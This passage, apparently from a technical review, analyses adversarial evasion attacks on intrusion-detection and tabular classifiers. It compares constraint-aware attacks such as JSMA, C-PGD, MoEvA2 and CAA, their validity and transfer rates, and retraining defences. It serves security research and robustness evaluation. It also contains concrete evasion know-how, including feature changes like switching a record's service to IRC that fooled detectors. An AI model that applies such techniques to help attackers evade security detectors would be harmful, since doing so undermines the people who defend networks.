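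Categorical features must also take valid values. One-hot encoding gives each category a column and puts a 1 in exactly one of them, so a TCP record might have the values (1, 0, 0) in its columns for TCP, UDP and ICMP. An attack that changes every column by 0.1 could produce (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), which doesn't represent any protocol. Rounding restores TCP, which undoes that part of the attack. To change the protocol, an attacker has to change two columns by 1 each, then pick a service and a status flag that the new protocol allows.

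Durations and counts also constrain each other. The average gap between packets follows from the duration and the number of packets. In UNSW-NB15, a traffic dataset from 2015, the round-trip time for setting up a connection is the sum of two shorter delays. Changing the timing of packets can alter how the exporter groups them, so the attacker may get different records from the ones she planned.

### Deleting, repairing or avoiding invalid records

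Deleting an attack's invalid results lowers $v$, while repairing them may undo the attack and lower $s$. A constraint-aware attack is limited to valid changes at each step.

In *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022), Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues describe how their constraint-aware attack treats a record of a TFTP file transfer, which runs over UDP. If the gradient favours changing the service to FTP, which runs over TCP, the algorithm also switches the protocol to TCP, sets to zero every feature that TCP records do not have, and from then on searches only the features that TCP allows. A filter would instead delete the changed record because it combines FTP with UDP, and a repair might change the service back to TFTP.

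A filter therefore measures how often an attack designed without the rules happens to satisfy them. That can poorly predict what an attacker who knows the rules could do, as in Simonetto and colleagues' botnet experiment.

### What a filter leaves

*Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) filters out adversarial examples whose feature values don't fit together. The researchers trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network of fully connected layers, on NSL-KDD and attacked it by altering only malicious records. Their filter rounds the yes-or-no columns, then keeps a record if it has exactly one protocol and a service and flag that go with that protocol. Depending on the attack, up to 80.3% of the adversarial examples failed this check.

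JSMA, which changes a few influential features at a time, performed relatively well, and the researchers consider it the most practical of the attacks they tested. They consider FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps, less suitable because these attacks change every feature. The attack by Carlini and Wagner (C&W), which searches for the smallest change that fools the model, produced the fewest invalid examples.

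The share of invalid examples may partly reflect the software. The paper describes rounding to the nearest whole number, but its printed algorithm casts values to integers, which in most programming languages drops the fraction. If an attack lowered a value in a protocol column from 1 to 0.97, the cast would turn it into 0, and the filter would delete a record that rounding would have kept. The algorithm also checks fewer rules than the paper's discussion of "numerical dependencies" implies. It does not check whether durations, byte counts and packet counts fit together.

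For most attacks, filtering lowered "severity" on the MLP by between 52.49% and 99.84%. The researchers don't define severity, but it is probably the percentage of examples that the classifier gets wrong, calculated over all examples before filtering and over only the remaining ones afterwards. The next table, which gives the severity of examples crafted on the MLP and tested on seven other classifiers, supports this reading. One value rises after filtering, which could not happen if the deleted examples still counted as failed attacks.

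| Target model | JSMA | FGSM | DeepFool | C&W | PGD | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 36.32 → 25.55 | 36.09 → 1.61 | 26.36 → 1.70 | 35.84 → 25.55 | 53.80 → 1.70 | 51.84 → 1.70 |
| Decision tree | 36.99 → 23.29 | 32.56 → 2.26 | 34.16 → 2.35 | 32.83 → 23.29 | 37.96 → 2.35 | 45.33 → 2.35 |
| Random forest | 41.61 → 4.27 | 42.11 → 4.18 | 48.45 → 4.27 | 39.20 → 31.39 | 48.03 → 4.27 | 48.03 → 4.27 |
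| Nearest neighbour | 35.39 → 44.13 | 35.77 → 0.76 | 38.65 → 0.85 | 35.29 → 25.75 | 38.42 → 0.85 | 37.65 → 0.85 |
| Convolutional network (CNN) | 23.83 → 9.98 | 23.19 → 0.07 | 41.32 → 0.08 | 8.53 → 1.92 | 54.38 → 0.16 | 54.69 → 0.16 |
| CNN + LSTM | 25.84 → 7.84 | 24.05 → 0.05 | 39.81 → 0.04 | 10.14 → 0.53 | 53.80 → 0.16 | 53.51 → 0.15 |
| CNN + BiLSTM | 23.05 → 5.14 | 13.73 → 0.04 | 17.42 → 0.00 | 10.53 → 0.44 | 37.92 → 0.16 | 31.47 → 0.15 |

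(DeepFool moves an input just past the nearest decision boundary. LSTM and BiLSTM are network layers that process sequences.)

PGD's severity against the SVM fell by 52.1 percentage points, or 97% of its original value. Deleting invalid examples cannot explain the whole drop, even if deleted examples counted as failures. At least 19.7% of PGD's examples were valid, so if those had fooled the SVM as often as the rest, severity would have stayed above 10%. The valid examples fooled the SVM at most 8.6% of the time.

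It is unclear how much of that is a loss of transfer, because the table also counts examples that did not fool the MLP. Some of the errors may not come from the attacks. On each of the first four classifiers, DeepFool, PGD and BIM have identical severity after filtering, which would be a strange coincidence for three different attacks. The filter may have left mostly records that these attacks had hardly changed, and the classifiers may have made their ordinary errors on them.

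The table gives little support to the paper's conclusion that restricting examples to valid inputs "often amplifies their impact on model vulnerability". Only one of the 42 comparisons shows an increase, for JSMA against the nearest-neighbour classifier.

The researchers also tried more complex surrogates. PGD, FGSM, BIM and DeepFool produced no valid examples with a convolutional network, which the researchers interpret as a sign that complex models are more robust under constraints. But these attacks don't search for valid examples, so their failure to produce any is weak evidence of how many exist.

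### Repairing the results

Alhussien, Aleroud and colleagues (2024), in *Constraining Adversarial Attacks on Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, ran each attack first and then adjusted its results to satisfy four types of constraint:

- The protocol, service and connection state stay fixed.
- Every value keeps its legal type and stays within the range found in the data.
- Features that depend on each other keep their relationship, whether it comes from a formula or from a regression on the data.
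- Each feature keeps roughly the same mean and standard deviation as before the attack.

The last type of constraint is not a rule of networking, so traffic that breaks it may look unusual but is still possible. The same is true of traffic that breaks a regression constraint, which describes how two features usually vary together. These constraints are therefore stricter than validity requires, and some of the protection they seem to give may come from requiring the attacker's traffic to look normal.

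The researchers used UNSW-NB15 and IoT-23, a collection of traffic from 20 infected and three uninfected household devices. Their network classified 95% of unaltered records correctly. The table shows how often untargeted white-box attacks succeeded.

| Dataset and attack | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15, DeepFool | 99.99% | at most 0.001% |
| UNSW-NB15, C&W | 99.30% | 42.20% |
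| IoT-23, DeepFool | 95.15% | 34.36% |

It makes sense that DeepFool suffered most, since a small repair can move its examples back across the boundary. But the 0.001% figure deserves little weight because it is hard to reconcile with a later experiment, in which constrained DeepFool examples crafted on a nearly identical network fooled the same detector 47.7% of the time. Examples made on another network should not do much better than examples made on the detector itself.

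After repair, only 80.88% of the DeepFool examples and 75.85% of the C&W examples obeyed the rules. The success rates include the invalid examples, so they overstate how often an attacker could succeed. If the 75.85% applies to the C&W attack in the table, between 18% and 42% of attempts produced a record that was both valid and successful.

Constraints made almost no difference to ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients by querying the model. The researchers ran it on a decision tree, whose output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold, so small test steps usually show no gradient. On UNSW-NB15, ZOO succeeded in at most about 20% of untargeted attempts even without constraints, which left less room for constraints to lower its success rate.

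Transfer depended more on the similarity of the two models than on the constraints. The researchers crafted examples on one network and tested them on another with the same layers but trained with a different optimization method. Unconstrained DeepFool examples fooled the second network 99.80% of the time. C&W examples transferred about equally well between the two networks with and without constraints. Most examples failed in both conditions on a deep belief network, which has a rather different design. ZOO's examples transferred poorly even between related models. Those made on a decision tree fooled that tree 19.5% of the time but fooled an ensemble of such trees less than 2%.

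The one apparent exception is constrained DeepFool, which transferred poorly even to the near-identical network. Alhussien and colleagues think this happened because the examples had already failed on the network they came from. They count every attempt when they measure transfer, so a low $s$ lowers the measured transferability even if $t$ has not fallen.

Constraints also affected how well retraining worked as a defence. After the researchers retrained a network on C&W examples, the success rate of DeepFool attacks fell from 99.3% to 33% without constraints, but only from 47.7% to 45% with them. Training against one constrained attack evidently gave little protection against another in this untargeted test, although constrained training examples did help against targeted attacks.

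### Searching within the rules

Sheatsley and colleagues found in 2020 that a constraint-aware attack fooled detectors almost every time, and argued that network constraints add no robustness. They repeated this conclusion in the 2022 journal version.

The rules come from the training data. A feature may be active with a given transport protocol only if at least one training record combines the two. On NSL-KDD, this leaves 112 columns for TCP, 29 for ICMP and 27 for UDP. The attack is a version of JSMA that can raise or lower each feature and checks the rules after every change. Its target label is "benign", and it changed an average of about four columns per record.

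To measure transfer, they split each training set into five parts, trained a network on each, and tested each network's adversarial examples on the other four networks. They also tested the examples on a logistic regression, an SVM, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier. For comparison, they ran an unconstrained version of the attack on MNIST digits and on GTSRB, a set of German road signs. The table shows the results averaged over all pairs of models.

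| Dataset | Input columns | Success on own model | Transfer to same kind of model | Transfer to other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD (traffic) | 123 | 99.6% | 68% | 34% |
| UNSW-NB15 (traffic) | 196 | 100% | 79% | 47% |
| MNIST (digits) | 784 | 99.6% | 21% | 16% |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 2,700 | 96.6% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

Transfer between models of the same kind averages about 73% across the two traffic datasets. These figures cover records that the surrogate had correctly detected, and they are close to the conditional transfer rate because the attack fooled the surrogate nearly every time. An attack can have a high average success rate and still rarely work on one class of intrusion. In one run on NSL-KDD, the attack succeeded on 99% to 100% of records in three classes, but on only 4% of those in which a user tries to gain administrator rights.

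Sheatsley and colleagues also built universal perturbations, which apply the same changes to every record. They counted how often the first attack had altered each feature in each direction and kept the most frequent changes, in six columns for NSL-KDD and nine for UNSW-NB15. They then applied these changes to records not used in the count.

| Dataset | Columns changed | Success on own model | Transfer to same kind of model | Transfer to other kinds |
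|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 6 | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 9 | 96% | 96% | 63% |
| MNIST | 41 | 35% | 19% | 33% |
| GTSRB | 104 | 34% | 11% | 2% |

On network traffic, the researchers report an average transfer of 97% between models of the same kind. The image figures are harder to interpret. The formula divides the number of examples that fool the target by the number that fool the surrogate, but these need not be the same examples. When only a third of the examples fool the surrogate, that ratio can differ a lot from $t$.

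The universal perturbations probably transfer better because they make all their changes to every record, even when two of the changes would have been enough to disguise it, whereas JSMA stops as soon as it fools the surrogate. The researchers suggest that letting JSMA run longer would also improve its transfer but make the changes larger.

Even so, both attacks worked better on some targets than on others. Universal perturbations from UNSW-NB15 fooled the SVM 99% of the time on average, but the decision tree only 23%. These perturbations all came from the same kind of surrogate under the same constraints, so the gap has to come from the target models.

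In a separate white-box test, Sheatsley and colleagues fixed random sets of features in NSL-KDD. They used 317 malicious records, mostly those that the model classified most confidently, and tried 55,723 sets, for more than 17 million attempts. The success rate started to fall noticeably once the attacker controlled only about 12 of the 41 features, and was just under 50% with five. This attacker searched only among the features she could change, unlike the attackers in the digit experiment by Suciu and colleagues.

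The earlier attacks relied mainly on two features. They set the service to IRC, a chat protocol, and raised the number of times a connection accessed certain files, because most records with those values are benign. A random set of five features includes at least one of these two only 23% of the time, so a success rate near 50% means the detector had other weaknesses too. The test did not measure transfer, so it is unknown whether a second detector would have had the same weaknesses.

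### Why traffic and images are hard to compare

In the tables, constrained attacks on traffic seem to transfer far better than unconstrained attacks on images. In 2020, Sheatsley and colleagues suggested that transfer is stronger in lower-dimensional spaces. In the journal version, they replaced that sentence with the claim that transfer is stronger among intrusion detectors. Neither version includes an unconstrained attack on the traffic data, which would be needed to measure the effect of the constraints.

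Having more columns is a plausible cause of weaker transfer. Per-input attacks transferred worst on the road signs, which have the most columns, and the researchers think complex models have more ways to separate the same data, so their boundaries lie further apart. But transfer was higher on UNSW-NB15 than on NSL-KDD, even though UNSW-NB15 has more columns. The pattern is only suggestive, because there are just four datasets and they differ in many other ways.

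The traffic models were also much less accurate than the digit networks. In the run mentioned above, the test data contained 6,416 malicious records, and the surrogate classified 2,532 of them, or 39%, as benign before any attack. The researchers attacked only the rest. Another detector may have missed some of those even before they were altered, and the transfer rate counts each such miss as a success. This can have little effect on the digit results, because those networks were 98% accurate.

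The number and size of the classes also matter, because a transfer counts only if the target model gives the label the attacker chose. NSL-KDD has five labels, and 43% of its test records are benign, so an altered record that no longer resembles an intrusion has a good chance of being classified as benign. An altered road sign, by contrast, has to be classified as one particular sign out of 42.

The researchers let the universal perturbations change about 4% of the columns in every dataset, which means six columns in NSL-KDD and 104 in the road signs. Equal percentages do not make these attackers equally strong, because a single traffic column can determine the label almost by itself if nearly all records with a particular value in that column are benign, whereas no single pixel identifies a road sign.

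The models also differed, with fully connected networks for traffic and convolutional networks for images. Each NSL-KDD network was trained on about 25,000 records, but each road-sign network had only about 4,400 pictures, or roughly 100 per sign. Decision boundaries might vary more between networks trained on so few examples, which would lower transfer whatever the kind of data.

Finally, the traffic is old and partly artificial. NSL-KDD goes back to 1999, and a commercial generator produced the traffic in UNSW-NB15. The link between IRC and harmless traffic may be an artifact of the dataset. Detectors trained on the same data would all learn it, and attacks that exploit it would transfer well between them, but perhaps not to a detector trained on another company's network.

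A fairer test would use the same records, detectors and budget, and change only whether the rules apply. The attack would search properly both with and without the rules, and would continue after its first success.

### Where the three studies agree

Much of the disagreement disappears when the results are split into $v \times s \times t$.

| Study | Treatment of the rules | $v$ | Success on own model | Transfer |
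|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* | deletes invalid results | as low as 20% | falls by 52% to 99.8% for most attacks | not separable from $s$ |
| Alhussien and colleagues | repairs results | 76% to 100% | C&W falls from 99% to 42% | depends on how similar the models are |
| Sheatsley and colleagues | searches within the rules | 100% by design | almost 100% | 68% to 79% for the same kind of model, 34% to 47% for others |

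The large losses are in $v$ and $s$, in the two studies whose attacks did not limit their search to examples that follow the rules. None of the three studies shows that constraints lower $t$. Only Alhussien and colleagues compared transfer with and without constraints in a way that is relevant to this question. In the cases where their constrained examples still fooled the surrogate reasonably often, transfer to a similar network hardly changed.

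The two studies also differ in which features the attacker may change. Sheatsley and colleagues let the attacker switch protocol and service, and the attacker often set the service to IRC. Alhussien and colleagues forbid both changes. A record that changes from a file transfer to a chat session may satisfy every protocol rule, but it is doubtful whether it still describes the same intrusion. Some of the robustness that Alhussien and colleagues found could therefore be real, in which case a better attack would not remove it.

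They tried to settle this by building their own constraints into JSMA and repeating the transfer test on UNSW-NB15. Compared with the results Sheatsley and colleagues had reported, success on the attacked model and transfer to the same kind of model were lower, but transfer to logistic regression and the SVM was higher. This suggests that the choice of constraints matters, and that stricter constraints do not lower transfer to every target. But they also used a different surrogate, a deep belief network, so the constraints were not the only difference between the two tests.

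The finding that similar models share weaknesses is less worrying if attackers rarely have a similar model. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025) argue in *Toward Realistic Adversarial Attacks in IDS* that experiments on intrusion detectors usually assume too much similarity between the attacker's surrogate model and the target. They propose scoring the feasibility of a transfer attack with a weighted sum of the overlap between the two models' features, the similarity of their designs, and the similarity of their training data. The overlap is the number of shared features divided by the number used by at least one model. If the surrogate has 40 features and the target has 50, with 30 in common, the overlap is 30/60, or 0.5.

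In the transfer tests by Sheatsley and colleagues, this overlap is 1, because every model used the same columns. Their training data came from the same source too, although the five networks shared no records. An attacker outside the company would have to guess which statistics its exporter computes. Guessing wrong would lower $t$. (Ennaji and colleagues also write that Alhussien and colleagues found higher attack success under constraints. The white-box results show the opposite.)

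### Records from altered packets

All three studies changed feature values directly. Espindola and colleagues tested how often such changes produce records inconsistent with how an exporter builds them. They trained an MLP on UNSW-NB15 and attacked the 4,788 denial-of-service records that it detected, changing the timing features, the volume features (packet lengths and byte counts) or both. All the original records satisfied the eight rules. The results below are for the largest budget, which let each rescaled feature move by a tenth of its range.

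| Features changed | Attack | Fooled the detector | Fooled it and broke no tested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | FGSM | 61.5% | 60.2% |
| Timing | PGD | 60.0% | 26.2% |
| Volume | FGSM | 72.4% | 0.9% |
| Volume | PGD | 81.4% | 0.02% |
| Both | FGSM | 60.8% | 0.9% |
| Both | PGD | 80.9% | 0.1% |

PGD on the volume features was the most successful attack but also the least valid. It fooled the detector with 3,895 records, and all but one of them broke a rule. The last column is the product $v \times s$, so even if this attack transferred perfectly, its end-to-end evasion rate would be only one record in 4,788.

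The timing attacks look much better partly because timing features can break only one of the eight rules, the one about flows without returning packets. The other seven concern only lengths and byte counts. No rule requires, say, the mean gap between packets to be below the longest gap, and some of the 60% would probably fail a longer list. The attacks were also not designed to satisfy the rules, so the low figures for volume are not evidence that a constraint-aware attack would fail.

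The researchers then examined records that the exporter had computed from traffic with changed timestamps, changed packet lengths or both. None of these records broke a rule. The correlation also kept its sign in all 219 pairs of features that are strongly correlated in the original traffic, whereas direct attacks that included timing features reversed it in 60 to 66 pairs. This is expected, since two fields that count the same bytes will agree if the exporter computes both from the same packets.

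An attacker who works this way gets consistent feature values but has less control over them. She has to find packets that move the statistics in the direction she wants and still carry out the intrusion. Sheatsley and colleagues consider this impractical by hand and suggest using a traffic generator that accepts constraints, such as the one used to create UNSW-NB15, but they did not test the idea. Espindola and colleagues did not measure whether the records from altered packets evaded the detector or whether the altered traffic still worked as an attack. For these records, $v$ is 1 under the tested rules, and $s$ and $t$ are unknown.

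## Tabular data, weak attack algorithms and unlike models

An attack on a loan or fraud model can fail because the model is robust or because the attack handles the rules badly. One way to find out which is to run a better attack under the same rules. The penalty-based PGD and the genetic algorithm that Simonetto and colleagues introduced in 2021 allow this comparison. On the loan network, the penalty-based PGD succeeded for 9.85% of applications and the genetic algorithm for 97.48%.

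### C-PGD: broken rules as a penalty

The weaker attack, constrained projected gradient descent (C-PGD), turns each rule into a penalty. If feature $a$ must not exceed feature $b$, the penalty is $a - b$ when that is positive and zero otherwise. If two quantities must be equal, the penalty is the absolute difference between them. When a record must satisfy both of two rules, their penalties add up, and when either will do, only the smaller one counts. With $\ell$ for the model's loss and $\omega_i$ for the rules, C-PGD looks for the change $\delta$ that achieves

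$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \epsilon}\; \ell(h(x+\delta),\,y) - \sum_i \text{penalty}(x+\delta,\,\omega_i).$$

It repeats four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of this expression over the mutable features.
2. Move each of them by a fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Repair the features involved in rules whose penalties are not convex, since the gradient leaves those out.
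4. Bring the result back within the perturbation budget.

An invented example shows how this can fail. Suppose an applicant's open accounts cannot outnumber her total accounts, and an altered application lists 12 open accounts and 10 in total. The penalty is 2, and its term in the gradient is −1 for open accounts and +1 for total accounts. If the model's loss has a gradient of +3 for open accounts and 0 for total accounts, the combined gradient is +2 and +1. Both are positive, so C-PGD raises both numbers by the same amount, and the application still breaks the rule by 2.

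Penalty terms are more likely to conflict when there are many rules. C-PGD produced no valid adversarial examples on the CTU-13 botnet data, which have 360 rules linking features. The researchers attribute this to the number of penalty terms, whose gradients can point in opposite directions.

### MoEvA2: an evolutionary search

The genetic algorithm, MoEvA2, needs the model's output probability but no gradient, so it also works on decision trees. It treats misclassification, the size of the change and the total penalty as three separate objectives.

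The search starts with a population of identical copies of the original record, which satisfies every rule. In each generation, the algorithm picks pairs of candidates and exchanges blocks of feature values between them. It then changes some mutable features at random, within their legal ranges. Finally, it scores the candidates on the three objectives and chooses which to keep.

It prefers candidates that no other candidate dominates. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on all three objectives and better on at least one. A candidate that fools the model but breaks a rule can therefore survive alongside a legal one that the model still detects, and their offspring may combine the strengths of both. C-PGD works on a single record, so it has no other candidates to combine. An attempt succeeds if the last generation contains a candidate that fools the model, stays within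 the budget and has a penalty of zero.

MoEvA2 succeeded for every record on the botnet neural network but did much worse on random forests. Its success rate was 41.51% on the loan data, 39.30% on Windows malware, 31.89% on phishing addresses and 5.41% on the botnet data. For every malware record, the search found a candidate that fooled the forest and a candidate that was valid and within the budget, but it found a single candidate that met all three conditions for only 39.30% of records. On the botnet data, it fooled the forest in only 7.62% of cases even when the researchers ignored the validity rules, so those rules don't explain most of the failures. The forest may be robust, or it may be hard for this particular search to attack.

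### CAPGD and CAA

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, suspected that C-PGD performed poorly on constrained tabular data because of weaknesses in its algorithm, rather than because gradients are of little use there. C-PGD reduced its step size on a fixed schedule, did not account for whether the search was making progress, could get stuck among invalid records, and always started from the original input.

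The replacement, CAPGD, halves its step when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the objective, or when the best value has stopped improving. It adds momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next. After each step, it recalculates any feature that a rule defines in terms of others, such as a loan's monthly instalment. It runs twice, once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget.

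A second attack, CAA, runs CAPGD and then uses MoEvA2 on the records CAPGD failed to break. The next table shows six of the 20 combinations of data and model. The data cover loans, phishing addresses, botnet traffic and the survival of intensive-care patients (WIDS), and the models are neural networks designed for tabular data. The figures are robust accuracy, the percentage of records the model still classifies correctly under attack. An invalid example counts as a failed attack. The test records all come from the class an attacker would want to escape, such as rejected loans.

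| Data and model | No attack | C-PGD | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Loans, STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 55.5 | 53.6 |
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6 | 91.9 | 10.9 | 8.9 |
| WIDS, TabNet | 79.7 | 76.0 | 10.2 | 5.3 |
| Botnet, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 |
| Botnet, VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 |

On the loan data, RLN appears completely robust to C-PGD but has almost no robustness to CAPGD, although both attacks use gradients, the same rules and the same budget. Across all models, CAPGD found adversarial examples for 6,597 records on which neither C-PGD nor another gradient attack, LowProFool, succeeded. C-PGD succeeded on only 132 records, and CAPGD succeeded on all of those too.

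On the botnet data, even CAPGD was ineffective, so the results there depend on the search. RLN kept a robust accuracy of 94.0% with the standard 100 generations. The robust accuracy of both RLN and VIME fell below 40% with 200 generations and to zero with 1,000. Enlarging the perturbation budget made little difference. TabTransformer and STG withstood both the longer searches and the larger budgets. They are the study's best candidates for real robustness, but RLN also looked robust at 100 generations, so an even longer search might still break them.

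The two parts of CAA, CAPGD and MoEvA2, each break records that the other doesn't. In a comparison that also included a graph-search attack called BF*, CAPGD broke 477 records that neither of the other attacks broke, and MoEvA2 broke 953. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) describes an earlier version of CAA that ran C-PGD, CAPGD and MoEvA2 in turn. In its example, the two gradient attacks, C-PGD and CAPGD, together produced valid adversarial examples for about a third of the records, and MoEvA2 did so for another 65.5%.

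*TabularBench* (Simonetto, 2024) uses CAA as the standard test for more than 200 tabular models, covering finance, healthcare and security, and includes seven defences inspired by work on images. A common test makes models easier to compare, but a high score means only that CAA failed with the effort the benchmark allowed.

### The wrong attack can make a model look robust

In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) show how the choice of attack affects the robustness score of a detector built from decision trees. They attacked the detector directly, without a surrogate, using 1,000 records of network traffic. The detector used only four features: the number of bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the connection state.

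HopSkipJump, an attack designed for images that needs only the model's predictions, changed 81.8% of those predictions when its output did not have to be valid data, but it put values as high as 247,739 into yes-or-no columns. When the researchers rounded its results and restored one active category per feature, the rate fell to 42.9%. A2PM, which changes numbers within intervals learned from the data and swaps categories for valid combinations, changed 89.2% of the predictions.

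The researchers combined three measures of attack success into a robustness score from 0 to 100, giving much less weight to unrealistic or invalid examples. With the original image attacks, the detector scored 73 in the worst case, which counts as "robust". With attacks adapted to tables, it scored 13. The first score was higher mostly because the image attacks could not produce examples that met the rules for valid data.

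The 89.2% includes harmless records that the detector flagged after A2PM altered them, so it does not measure how often an intruder would escape detection. A2PM could also change the protocol and the connection state, which might leave the traffic unable to carry out the intrusion. In a targeted test, where only a "benign" label counted as success, A2PM still succeeded for 84.5% of the malicious records.

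### Retraining against weak and strong attacks

A weak attack is also a poor source of training examples. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues retrained the loan network on valid adversarial examples from either C-PGD or MoEvA2, then attacked it again with both. For a fair comparison, they used only training records on which both attacks had succeeded, and the same number of examples from each. A third version of the network used engineered rules instead. The figures are attack success rates.

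| Loan network | C-PGD succeeds | MoEvA2 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.85% | 97.48% |
| Retrained on C-PGD examples | 8.78% | 94.90% |
| Retrained on MoEvA2 examples | 2.70% | 85.20% |
| Engineered rules added | 0.00% | 80.43% |

Retraining on MoEvA2 examples cut C-PGD's success rate by almost three quarters, but MoEvA2 still succeeded on 85.20% of applications, so testing with C-PGD alone would have overstated the benefit. The test was demanding because both attacks had four times the perturbation budget used to make the training examples. On the botnet network, retraining on MoEvA2 examples cut MoEvA2's success rate from 100% to 0.8%, so retraining can work much better on some data than on others.

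The engineered rules need a different interpretation because the penalty was useless to C-PGD. The researchers gave the network extra yes-or-no features, each recording whether exactly one of two existing features was at or above its average. An attacker who changed the existing features had to update the extra ones to match. But the extra features jump between 0 and 1, so they have no helpful gradient.

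In a deployed system, however, the lender's software would calculate the extra features from the application, so every real application would satisfy the new rules, and the rules would not limit what an applicant could submit. She could search over the original features and let the software fill in the rest. The extra features may have made the network itself more robust, but the attacks in this test also had a harder search problem than a real applicant would.

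The 2024 study retrained its networks on PGD examples and tested them with CAA. The RLN loan model's robust accuracy rose from 0% to 63.0%, but VIME's rose only from 2.4% to 10.4%. Some retrained models were useless. Even without an attack, TabNet classified 0% of the rejected loans correctly, so it must have accepted them all. On the intensive-care data, TabNet's accuracy before any attack rose from 79.7% to 98.4%, and its robust accuracy rose from 5.3% to 58.4%. These tests included only patients who had died, so a model that predicted death for nearly everyone would score just as well.

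Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, found the same dependence on the attack in a newer kind of model. A tabular foundation model is a transformer pretrained on large numbers of synthetic tables. It classifies rows of a new table by using labelled rows from that table as context, without changing its weights. The researchers therefore tried to make two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, more robust by changing the context. They divided the context into five parts, attacked each in turn while the model used the other four as context, and replaced the original rows with the attacked versions, keeping the correct labels.

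The table shows TabPFNv2's robust accuracy on phishing addresses. Without an attack, it stayed between 95% and 98% throughout.

| Context | Under CAPGD | Under CAA |
|---|---|---|
| Original rows | 47.6% | 25.2% |
| Rows altered by CAPGD | 94.7% | 25.9% |
| Rows altered by CAA | 96.1% | 69.4% |

A tester who used CAPGD both to build the defence and to evaluate it would conclude that the problem was nearly solved, but evaluating the same defence with CAA shows almost no improvement. CAA's examples made a better context, though they took much longer to produce because the search is slow.

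### Trees and networks near a boundary

Tree ensembles remain common for tabular data, so an attacker will often use a neural surrogate against a tree-based target. The widely used XGBoost adds up the outputs of many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. A tree tests one feature at a time against a threshold, so its decision boundary is made of flat pieces, each perpendicular to one feature axis. A neural network can combine features smoothly, so its boundary can run at any angle. If there is little training data near the boundary, the two models can agree on almost every real record and still disagree about records the attacker has altered.

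Suppose a network flags a record when its two features add up to more than 1, and a tree flags it when both features exceed 0.45. Both models flag the record (0.60, 0.60). The network's gradient gives the two features equal weight, so an attacker who stops as soon as she fools the network might submit (0.49, 0.49), which the tree still flags. An attacker working on the tree would lower only one feature, to 0.44. The network would still flag that record, because the sum is 1.04. If the first attacker continued to (0.44, 0.44), she would fool both models.

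Restricting the features can help an attack transfer in this situation. If the first feature is fixed at 0.60, the attacker has to lower the second to 0.39 to fool the network, and that value is also past the tree's threshold. The restricted example needs a larger change than the one at (0.49, 0.49), but it transfers. The random forest results in the malware experiment by Demontis and colleagues suggest that this benefit may not carry over to a large ensemble.

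Because a tree's gradient is zero almost everywhere, gradient alignment between a network and a tree is undefined at nearly every input, and the first-order formula predicts no transfer. Transfer to a tree depends on steps large enough to cross its thresholds. A surrogate's gradient can still point in a useful direction if both models have learned that, say, a higher debt ratio means more risk. But it doesn't show how far away the tree's next threshold is, so the attacker may use part of her perturbation budget on features that never reach one.

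### Transfer between trees, networks and foundation models

Few studies have measured transfer on tabular data. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 papers on tabular attacks, of which 15 tested transfer and 28 enforced rules between features. Djilani and colleagues made one of the broadest comparisons, using nine models as both surrogates and targets on three datasets. They crafted adversarial examples with CAA on each surrogate and tested them on every other model. The table shows XGBoost's robust accuracy.

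| Surrogate | Loans | Phishing | WIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 67.9% | 97.4% | 80.4% |
| XGBoost itself | 10.3% | 16.3% | 35.7% |
| Random forest | 42.1% | 63.0% | 72.3% |
| RLN | 11.8% | 57.0% | 70.7% |
| STG | 58.5% | 77.4% | 73.2% |
| TabNet | 24.2% | 77.9% | 67.4% |
| TabTransformer | 29.1% | 46.6% | 60.8% |
| VIME | 10.2% | 72.9% | 66.5% |
| TabPFNv2 | 32.7% | 53.1% | 57.3% |
| TabICL | 36.8% | 61.3% | 56.7% |

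The best surrogate was VIME for loans, TabTransformer for phishing and TabICL for intensive care. On the intensive-care data, attacks crafted on TabICL reduced XGBoost's accuracy from 80.4% to 56.7%, about half the drop from a direct attack. The random forest, a tree-based model like XGBoost, was a worse surrogate than either foundation model on all three datasets. The researchers conclude that transfer varies widely with the dataset and the architectures. An attacker who cannot test surrogates against the target could easily pick a bad one.

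These figures count every test record, so they mix the attack's success on the surrogate with its transfer to XGBoost. Comparing how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost roughly separates the two.

| Data and surrogate | Surrogate's loss | XGBoost's loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, VIME | 64.3 | 57.7 | 90% |
| Loans, TabICL | 49.5 | 31.1 | 63% |
| Loans, STG | 13.4 | 9.4 | 70% |
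| WIDS, TabNet | 74.2 | 13.0 | 18% |
| WIDS, TabICL | 45.0 | 23.7 | 53% |
| WIDS, RLN | 16.6 | 9.7 | 58% |

On the loan data, STG's examples rarely fooled either XGBoost or STG itself. Relative to their success on the surrogate, they transferred slightly better than TabICL's. On the intensive-care data, TabNet's examples had a high success rate on the surrogate but transferred poorly. These ratios are not conditional transfer rates, because some examples that fooled XGBoost may have failed on the surrogate. But they indicate that low evasion came mainly from a low $s$ for STG and a low $t$ for TabNet.

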